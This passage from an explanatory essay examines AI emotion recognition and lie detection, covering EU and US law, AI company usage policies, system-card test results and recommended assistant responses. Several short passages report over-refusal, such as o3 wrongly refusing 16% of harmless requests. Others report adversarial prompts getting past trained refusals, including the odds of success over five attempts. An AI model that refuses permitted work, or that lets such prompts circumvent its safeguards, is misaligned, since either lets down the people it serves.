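| Watch infers its wearer's mood from heart rate and tells only the wearer | High-risk |
| Police body camera flags an "aggressive posture" | High-risk |
| Border kiosk scores a traveller's credibility | High-risk |
| Program infers a voter's politics from her face | Banned |
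| Car camera detects a driver falling asleep and sounds an alarm | Not emotion recognition |
| Broadcaster counts newsreaders' smiles | Not emotion recognition |

The Act's treatment of borders is hard to reconcile with its reasons for the workplace ban. If software cannot reliably tell what an employee feels from her face, it will be no more reliable at passport control, and an asylum seeker has even less power over a border guard than an employee has over her manager. Defenders of the Act can answer that it imposes real duties for high-risk systems. Developers must use suitable data, document how the system works and allow for human oversight. Some organisations that use the system must assess its effect on fundamental rights, and people may have a right to an explanation of decisions about them. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and gives no figure, so how accurate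 a system must be depends largely on how strictly regulators interpret the word.

A use classified as high-risk can still be illegal. Annex III covers police and border tools only where other EU or national law permits them, so a country can forbid lie detectors at its borders.

*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, an introductory note to the EU's AI Act by the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, explains that organisations must generally tell people when they use emotion recognition on them. The Act exempts systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crimes, so a suspect may never learn that software has analysed his face.

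### Which rules apply now

The bans described above have applied since 2 February 2025, but the EU has postponed most of the high-risk duties. Under the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties for uses listed in Annex III start on 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, however, the developer and the authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A border agency could therefore buy a lie detector next year and use it for more than two years before those duties apply.

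Despite the delay, most of the transparency rules kept their original dates, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

The same amendments make it easier to collect the data on race that auditors need to check a system for bias. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data for this purpose in exceptional cases. The amendments extend this permission, with the same safeguards, to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI, but only where collecting the data is strictly necessary.

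Enforcement has been slow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that a year after the bans began, no authority had announced any action under them. It gives 2 August 2025, when the provisions on fines took effect, as the date the bans became enforceable. But a 2026 European Commission report says that the rules on enforcing the bans apply only from 2 August 2026, and that countries were still choosing the responsible authorities.

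### Lie detectors in American courts

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, but its courts have been dealing with lie detectors for over a century. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man convicted of murder appealed because the trial judge had refused to hear evidence from the psychologist William Marston, who had measured the man's blood pressure during questioning and concluded that he was telling the truth. The appeal court in Washington agreed with the judge, holding that a scientific technique must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and that Marston's deception test had not.

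The court rejected the inference from blood pressure to honesty, though it didn't doubt that Marston could measure blood pressure. Construct validity concerns that inference. But the *Frye* test leaves courts to decide which experts make up the field, and polygraph examiners generally accept the polygraph while many psychologists don't.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced this test in federal courts. Federal judges now consider whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards control its use and whether experts accept it. Some states still use *Frye* or a version of it. A guilt score based on blinking would do badly under either test, since experts don't accept it and nobody has measured its error rate.

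*Daubert* allowed judges to admit polygraph evidence even though most scientists had not accepted the technique, but such evidence has had limited success. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), an airman who had passed a polygraph test about drug use wanted to use the result in his defense. Like Frye and the man in Gujarat, he hoped that a machine would be fairer to him than people were. The Supreme Court upheld a rule that excludes all polygraph evidence from military trials.

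### Lie detectors in hiring

The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or requesting that employees and applicants take a lie detector test. Its definition of a lie detector includes voice stress analysers and any similar mechanical or electrical device used to give an opinion about someone's honesty, whether or not the device works.

Government employers are exempt, which is why the Pentagon can screen its staff. A private employer may ask an employee to take a polygraph test while investigating a particular loss, such as a theft, if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that employee, but it may not dismiss him on the result alone. This exception for private employers resembles the one in the European ban on crime prediction, because both require evidence connected with the incident before anyone uses the technology.

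One question is whether software that scores video interviews counts as a similar device. Brendan Baker sued the pharmacy chain CVS in Massachusetts, where state law bans lie detectors in hiring and requires employers to tell applicants about the ban. He had recorded an interview on HireVue's platform, and he alleged that software from Affectiva had analysed his expressions to help judge his honesty. In 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, *Baker v. CVS Health*, because his claim was plausible enough to proceed. The judge did not decide whether the software was a lie detector.

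In *Deyerler v. HireVue*, applicants relied instead on an Illinois law that requires companies to get written consent before collecting scans of people's faces. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead the same year. HireVue had announced in 2021 that it no longer analysed applicants' faces. Since 2020, another Illinois law has required employers that use AI to analyse video interviews to tell applicants about the AI, explain how it works and get their consent. Neither law requires the program to distinguish good applicants from bad ones.

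### What OpenAI and Anthropic forbid

AI companies set their own rules, which apply even where no law does. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, follow the AI Act closely in places. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is broader on emotion and criminal justice.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Bars inferring it at work and in education, except when necessary for medical or safety reasons | Bars building or supporting systems or techniques that infer it in any setting, except for medical or safety reasons |
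| Crime | Bars predicting that someone will offend based solely on personal traits or profiling | Bars making or suggesting decisions in criminal justice, including whom to investigate, charge or sentence |
| Biometric data | Bars using it to evaluate or classify people | Bars using it to infer race, political opinions and the other traits on the AI Act's list |
| Police work | Requires OpenAI's approval | Bars surveillance and decisions about suspects, but allows legal research |

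Anthropic's rule on emotion would forbid a call centre to detect angry customers from their voices. OpenAI's would not, because the customers are neither at work nor at school, although the call centre might still break OpenAI's rule against classifying people by biometric data. Anthropic's policy doesn't prohibit analysis that people have agreed to, such as in an app they have opted into, unless the analysis serves a purpose the policy forbids. It is hard to tell from this whether a mood-tracking app for willing users would be acceptable.

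Both companies allow exceptions. OpenAI can approve particular partners for uses it otherwise prohibits, and Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with some government customers if it thinks the safeguards are adequate. A police force that cannot use the ordinary service for some purpose may therefore be able to negotiate an exception.

For hiring, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review any recommendation about a candidate, and the employer must tell the candidate that it used AI. An employer that meets both requirements could have Claude, Anthropic's AI model, rank applicants by their written answers, but not by how anxious they looked. OpenAI also requires human review before AI takes important actions in employment.

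OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies would probably both rule out the guilt score. OpenAI's forbids evaluating people by their biometric data, as the user would be doing here. Anthropic's would bar a detective from using the score to decide whether to investigate or charge the man. A curious viewer makes no such decision, but Anthropic also forbids rating people's trustworthiness without telling them or getting their consent, and a probability of guilt is close to such a rating.

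These rules govern what users may do, and a model may behave differently. OpenAI mentions technical safeguards in *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* but also expects customers to obey the law themselves. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes how developers filter training data and train models to refuse some requests that would break their policies. These measures make forbidden answers less common but don't rule them out. Safeguards can also block permitted requests, and Anthropic tells users that being blocked does not by itself mean they have broken its rules. If a model did give the user a figure for the man's guilt, that would not prove the user was allowed to ask for it.

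## How should an AI assistant answer a request to read guilt or intent from a face?

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (August 2024), a report on the model's risks and how the company tested them, contains a rule for similar requests about voices. GPT-4o could listen to a voice directly instead of reading a transcript. OpenAI called a conclusion about a speaker's intelligence, religion, personality or criminal history an ungrounded inference, along with any other conclusion that nobody could determine from the audio alone. It trained the model to refuse requests for such conclusions. If a user asked about something the audio could plausibly reveal, such as an accent, the model was supposed to hedge, for example by saying that the speaker sounded British.

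An early version of the model handled 60% of these requests correctly, and the released version handled 84%. OpenAI combined both kinds of request in each figure, so the remaining errors could be guesses about criminal records or needless refusals to name an accent.

The rule depends on what the evidence can support, rather than on how sensitive the answer is. An accent can be very sensitive for an asylum seeker, but a listener can often recognise one. OpenAI's list of ungrounded inferences also includes political views. Kosinski's experiment with neutral faces found that a face carries a little information about those views. A voice may too, but neither carries nearly enough to determine what any one person thinks. An assistant can therefore decline to guess without claiming that faces and voices reveal nothing.

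OpenAI's (2025) system card for two later models, o3 and o4-mini, extended the rule to images. The test questions included "who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?" The o3 model correctly refused 99% of ordinary requests and 92% of adversarial ones designed to get round its training. The smaller o4-mini correctly refused 95% and 81%. If o3's failures were independent, someone who tried five adversarial prompts would get at least one answer about a third of the time (1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 0.34).

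This card defines an ungrounded inference as one that the image and the user's text do not justify. An assistant could therefore state a woman's job if her badge reads "cardiologist" or the user has supplied her CV.

### What the companies' instructions say

OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) requires the assistant to consider relevant context, ignore irrelevant details and show no preference based on protected traits unless the law or the context requires it. Neither developers nor users can override this rule. In OpenAI's example, a proof of the Pythagorean theorem should get the same score whether the student is called Mike or Maria. The rule would clearly forbid an assistant from counting a man's race as evidence of guilt, but it wouldn't settle whether blinking is relevant, because that depends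 on the research.

A medical example in the same document is more useful here. A user says he gets dizzy when he stands up and asks what is wrong with him. The assistant should explain that dizziness has many possible causes and describe a typical one, but not announce a diagnosis. An assistant could treat a tense jaw the same way, describing what might cause it without inferring guilt or intent.

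Other parts of the Model Spec favour answering. OpenAI wants to give users as much freedom as is safe. If a user's purpose is unclear, the assistant should usually assume good intentions, and it should never ask about that purpose to decide whether to refuse. So it shouldn't ask the user with the interview clip why he wants to know. The better reason to decline is that his question can't be answered from the clip, whatever his motives.

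According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes are relevant to the request about the clip, which assumes that blink rate indicates guilt and that the assistant can measure it. In the 2025 version of the document, OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow it.

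In *System Prompts*, Anthropic publishes the instructions that Claude receives at the start of each conversation in its apps. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 lets Claude decline to give a one-word answer to a complex or contested question and explain why. That would cover a question like "guilty, yes or no?" Under the same prompt, Claude should also keep its caveats brief.

Willison (2024) reported that an older prompt contained an instruction for Claude to respond as if it were "completely face blind". This rule barred Claude from identifying people from their faces, so it would not by itself stop Claude from judging a stranger's character. The published prompts are also incomplete. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that Claude Fable 5.1 was following instructions that did not appear in the text Anthropic released.

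### How models have behaved

A model may refuse to judge a face and still have learned a stereotype about it. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) tested this on earlier-generation image models from Google and OpenAI. (This Datta is not the one who defined proxy discrimination.) They asked the models to alter computer-generated faces and to judge a random sample of 150 of them.

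| Request | Google's model | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the person in one photo is gay or straight | Consistently refused | Consistently refused |
| Say which of two people is more likely to be gay | Refused 92% | Refused 91% |
| Make a face look gay or straight, and of a given race | Refused almost none | Refused 17–30%, even after five tries |
| Make a face look like someone with or without a criminal record | Complied with over 97% | Complied with over 97% |

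The researchers trained classifiers to test whether the "criminal" faces differed from the "innocent" ones. The classifiers were right 71% to 87% of the time, depending on the model and the wording of the request, but did no better than chance at separating two halves of the same set. The range is uncertain because each figure comes from only three runs.

The wording of the request mattered a great deal. Under an earlier version of the prompt, OpenAI's model gave many of the "criminals" mugshot backgrounds and police placards, which made them easy to spot. It also refused 79% of requests to make a face look Black and criminal, compared with 17% of those to make one look Black and innocent. After the researchers told the models not to add text or make the picture look like a mugshot, the refusals almost disappeared. Even when the wording stayed the same, OpenAI's model sometimes refused a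 request about sexual orientation on one attempt and complied on the next.

A model can consistently refuse to infer a trait from a face and still draw that trait on request, though Datta and colleagues see a tension between the two. One of the prompts asked for a character in a thriller, and drawing a fictional villain doesn't accuse anybody. But the results show that the models associated a certain look with criminals. Refusals reveal little about whether a model makes this association. Qwen, an open model, refused none of the requests about race and sexual orientation, yet its "criminal" and "innocent" faces were hard to tell apart, with accuracies of 54% and 61%.

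A stereotype in the pictures can also affect what models write. The researchers showed models the faces altered to look gay or straight, without mentioning the alteration, and asked for a short character sketch of each. The models more often gave the "gay" faces jobs in fashion and theatre, and more often mentioned soccer for the "straight" ones. An assistant that only described the man in the interview clip might similarly let a stereotype about criminals into its description, although the researchers did not test this.

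Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, came closer to testing judgements of trustworthiness. They took 48 photographs of people such as doctors, cooks and lawyers, and used an image editor to make ten versions of each, changing the apparent race and sex of the face but not the clothes, pose or background. They showed pairs of versions to five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked which person looked better paid, which looked better educated, and which the user would feel more comfortable approaching.

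The models generally picked men as better paid and women as safer to approach. On income, they picked nearly every other group over the versions showing Black women, and they often picked those showing white men. The models differed in how they ranked the races on safety. Chen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and discarded 19% of the comparisons, mostly because a model refused. The prompt required a single letter with no explanation, and the models might have refused more often in ordinary conversation.

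The faces within each set differed only in race and sex, so the models had no other evidence about who was safe. Someone could defend the models' preference for women by pointing out that men commit most violent crime, but a user who asks whether a particular man looks dangerous would get a generalisation about men presented as an observation about him.

Neither study asked a model to judge who looked guilty. Datta and colleagues mention an audit of vision-language models that predict bail decisions, which they say raised similar concerns. The models in both studies are older than the ones most people now use, so the figures may not apply to current assistants.

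### Four possible policies

An assistant could respond to requests like these in four ways. The table shows each as a reply to someone who asks whether the man in the clip is guilty.

| Policy | Answer |
|---|---|
| Refuse | "I can't help with that." |
| Describe and decline | "His jaw looks tight and he often glances down, but that doesn't show whether he did it." |
| Give a hedged estimate | "It's hard to be sure, but I'd say about 60%." |
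| Comply | "Yes, he's guilty." |

Refusing is the simplest policy to train and test, and it never produces a false accusation. But a model trained to refuse may also turn away people with harmless requests. On OpenAI's standard test of this problem, o3 wrongly refused 16% of the harmless requests. Those requests were not about faces, but a model could easily make the same mistake with someone who only wants to know what is in a photograph. A bare refusal also leaves the user believing that blinking indicates guilt, and he may conclude that the assistant knows the answer and has been told to withhold it.

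In September 2025, OpenAI adopted a new approach to refusals called safe completion, which is meant to give more helpful and open answers near the limits of what a model may do. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add needlessly judgemental caveats.

When a user asks whether a man in an interview clip looks guilty, the assistant can describe his visible movements and decline to infer guilt, which the clip doesn't support. The user can then check the description against the clip and disagree with it. The description should avoid words that imply a judgment. "He glances down" reports a movement, while "he can't meet the interviewer's eyes" suggests shame. Even a neutral list of movements may sound like evidence when the question was about guilt, so the assistant should say plainly that it isn't, or leave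 the list out if the user doesn't need it.

An honest estimate of guilt from a face would tell the user almost nothing. As with a failed polygraph test, a sign multiplies the odds of guilt by how much more often guilty people show it than innocent people do. Untrained people who watch someone speak suspect liars only about 1.2 times as often as honest people. If reading a guilty face worked as well as that, a 50% chance of guilt would become 55%, and a 5% chance would become 6%. Blinking and jaw tension have no established ratio. If the assistant assumes a ratio of 1, the estimate stays where it started, so nearly all of the "60%" would come from an assumption the user never sees. The case for a hedged estimate is that adults can cope with uncertainty, and a cautious number might be better than the hunches they already form about faces. But "about 60%" still sounds like the result of a measurement,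 and the user may leave out the "about" when he repeats it.

The best argument for complying is the user's autonomy. An assistant will write a horoscope for someone who believes in astrology, and it could treat face reading as a similarly harmless belief. This is a good argument when the user bears the risk, but here the man in the clip bears it. The model errors listed in the Model Spec include inaccurate and damaging information about a person, which social media may then amplify. A viewer who posts that an AI found a named man guilty could do him serious harm.

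When asked to read guilt or hostile intent from a face, an assistant's best default is therefore to describe what is visible and decline to make the inference. It shouldn't apply this rule to every question about a face, because some of those questions have good answers.

### Six requests

The simplest version of this request is "Does he look guilty?" Most people who ask this want to know whether the man committed the crime, though some may only want to know how he comes across. An assistant could briefly explain the problem and offer another way to help: "I can't tell from his face whether he's guilty. An innocent man might look just as tense if he thought nobody believed him. If you tell me what he's accused of and what he says happened, I can help you check his story."

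The user with the interview clip asked for a probability "using only blink rate, gaze and jaw tension, not his race". The assistant must first check whether it can measure these features. Suppose the man blinks 31 times a minute and each blink lasts a fifth of a second, so his eyes are closed for about six seconds of every minute. A model that receives one frame every two seconds gets 30 frames a minute, and only about three of them show closed eyes. It can't count his blinks from those frames, so if it reports "31", it has made the number up. If it can run a program on the full video, it can count them.

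A good answer might be: "I can run a program to count his blinks, but you can't get a probability of guilt from the count. Nobody has shown that guilty people blink, look away or clench their jaws more in interviews like this one. Leaving out his race was a sensible precaution, but it doesn't make the other features evidence." The last sentence matters because the user has tried to be fair, and a lecture about prejudice would miss his point.

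A blind user sends a photograph from a family dinner and asks what expression her brother has. Sighted guests could form an impression of his face without asking anyone, and she wants the same access. The assistant should answer fully: "He's looking at his plate with his eyebrows lowered and his lips pressed together. Many people would say he looks annoyed, though he might just be thinking." Her question is partly about how his face would strike other people, which a model can report reasonably well. If she asks whether he is angry with her, the assistant can repeat the impression and suggest that she ask him. Refusing to use any emotion word would do little to protect her brother and would leave her knowing less than the others at the table.

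Suppose an employer uploads a recorded job interview and asks an AI assistant to score the applicant's honesty and enthusiasm. The assistant should decline to score either from her face or voice. Such scoring may also break the law and the company's usage policy. The assistant can still help with most of what the employer needs. It could say, "I can't judge honesty or enthusiasm from how she looks or sounds. If you send me the transcript and the job requirements, I can compare her answers with each requirement and quote the passages I relied on. You should check my comments before you decide." Working from the transcript is better than telling the model to ignore her face, because applicants' photographs influenced models' later judgements in research cited by Chen and colleagues.

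The employer should also check the transcript, in case the software misunderstood her accent. OpenAI tested GPT-4o with 27 English-speaking voices from a wide range of countries, and its answers were only slightly less accurate than with the company's standard voices. That is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that the software will transcribe every applicant correctly.

If a researcher asks for help testing a program said to detect lies, the assistant should help, because such tests are how people find out that a detector doesn't work. It could begin: "I'd keep each speaker's clips in either the training set or the test set, never both. Then I'd test the program on recordings from a different source and report the false positive rate for each group separately. How do you know which speakers were lying?" The last question is about the labels, not the researcher's motives.

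The assistant can also work out how many clips the researcher needs. If the program wrongly accuses about 10% of honest people, and the researcher wants to know that rate to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence, she needs roughly

0.10 × 0.90 × (1.96 / 0.03)² ≈ 384

clips of honest people from each group, each showing a different person. Many of the collections that researchers have used to test such programs are smaller than that in total. If she asks the assistant to label the clips as truthful or deceptive by watching them, it should decline, since her program would then be tested against another model's guesses.

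If a programmer wants to build a drowsiness alarm for his own car, the assistant can write the code. It might recommend measuring how long his eyes stay mostly closed, setting the threshold from recordings of him wide awake, and testing the alarm at night and with his glasses on. It should also help him choose how cautious the alarm should be. Suppose the program checks his eyes once a minute and wrongly classifies him as drowsy in 1% of checks. If the errors are independent, he has about a 45% chance of at least one false alarm in an hour (1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45). Cutting the error rate to 0.1% reduces that to about 6%, but a stricter threshold might also make the alarm sound too late.

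In a comparable case from OpenAI's Model Spec, an assistant watches a user cook over live video. The assistant should say nothing when he briefly walks away from a lit stove, and speak up when black smoke comes from the pan. The camera can show the danger in both examples.

### Changing one detail

The assistant's answer should depend on the specific question as well as the subject matter. Suppose the user with the interview clip instead asks only whether the man blinked more after the interviewer mentioned the money. A program can count the blinks, and the assistant can report the result. If the man did blink more and the user asks what that means, the assistant should give several possible explanations, such as a bright light, a dry studio or an unpleasant question, and say that it can't tell which is correct.

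New evidence also changes what the assistant can say. If the user adds that the police found the man's fingerprints inside the safe, the assistant can discuss how strong that evidence is and whether he had an innocent reason to open it. It would then be using facts from the user's text to answer a question about guilt, and the man's expression would still add no evidence.

The stakes matter too. Friends playing a party game might film each other telling true or false stories and ask the assistant to spot the lies. It can play along and say that it is guessing, since the players will soon reveal the truth and a wrong answer will hurt nobody. A shop manager might upload similar clips of his staff and ask who took the missing cash. The assistant would be no better at spotting the liar, but its guess could get an honest cashier fired.

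Consent makes the biggest difference when people ask about themselves. A defendant preparing to give evidence might upload a practice video and ask whether he looks guilty. The assistant can tell him that he looks down whenever he is asked about money, and that some jurors may take this for dishonesty. He wants to know how he will come across, and the advice could protect him from the same kind of prejudice that the man in the clip faces. A job applicant's consent to a recorded interview counts for less, because she may lose the job if she refuses.

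A suspect's consent does not make a worthless measurement informative. The man in Gujarat who asked for brain mapping badly wanted the test, and an innocent suspect might be just as eager for an AI to declare his face honest. The assistant should decline to give favourable scores as well as unfavourable ones, because neither is informative. If it gave only favourable scores, people would soon take a refusal as a sign of guilt.

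### What the assistant can offer instead

People who ask whether someone is guilty usually want to know what happened, and what a person says in an interview is often more useful for that than their face. Suppose the man in the clip says he took the 6.10 train to Leeds, had dinner with his sister, and heard about the burglary the next morning. The assistant can pick out the statements that somebody could check and suggest how.

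| He says that | What could check it | An innocent reason for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| He took the 6.10 train to Leeds | The timetable, his ticket | He has the time slightly wrong |
| He had dinner with his sister | The restaurant's records, her account | She booked under another name |
| He heard about the burglary the next morning | The messages on his phone | Someone told him that night, but he didn't open the message |

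The last column is important because an assistant that looks only for contradictions will find some in almost any honest account. The records also have limits. A ticket shows only that somebody bought it, and a phone's location doesn't prove who was carrying it. But each record can count for the man as well as against him, and would probably look different if his story were false.

How much the assistant should help depends on who is asking. A detective can lawfully obtain phone records, and a defence lawyer can ask the restaurant for its bookings. A viewer curious about a case in the news can check the timetable and read what reporters saw in court, but the assistant shouldn't help him track a stranger's movements. It could instead explain what the prosecution has to prove and which facts the two sides dispute.

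An assistant can also make mistakes when it compares the man's statements with records, such as mishearing the time of the train or using the timetable for the wrong day. It should therefore give the timestamp of each statement in the clip and name the record it used, so that the user can check both.
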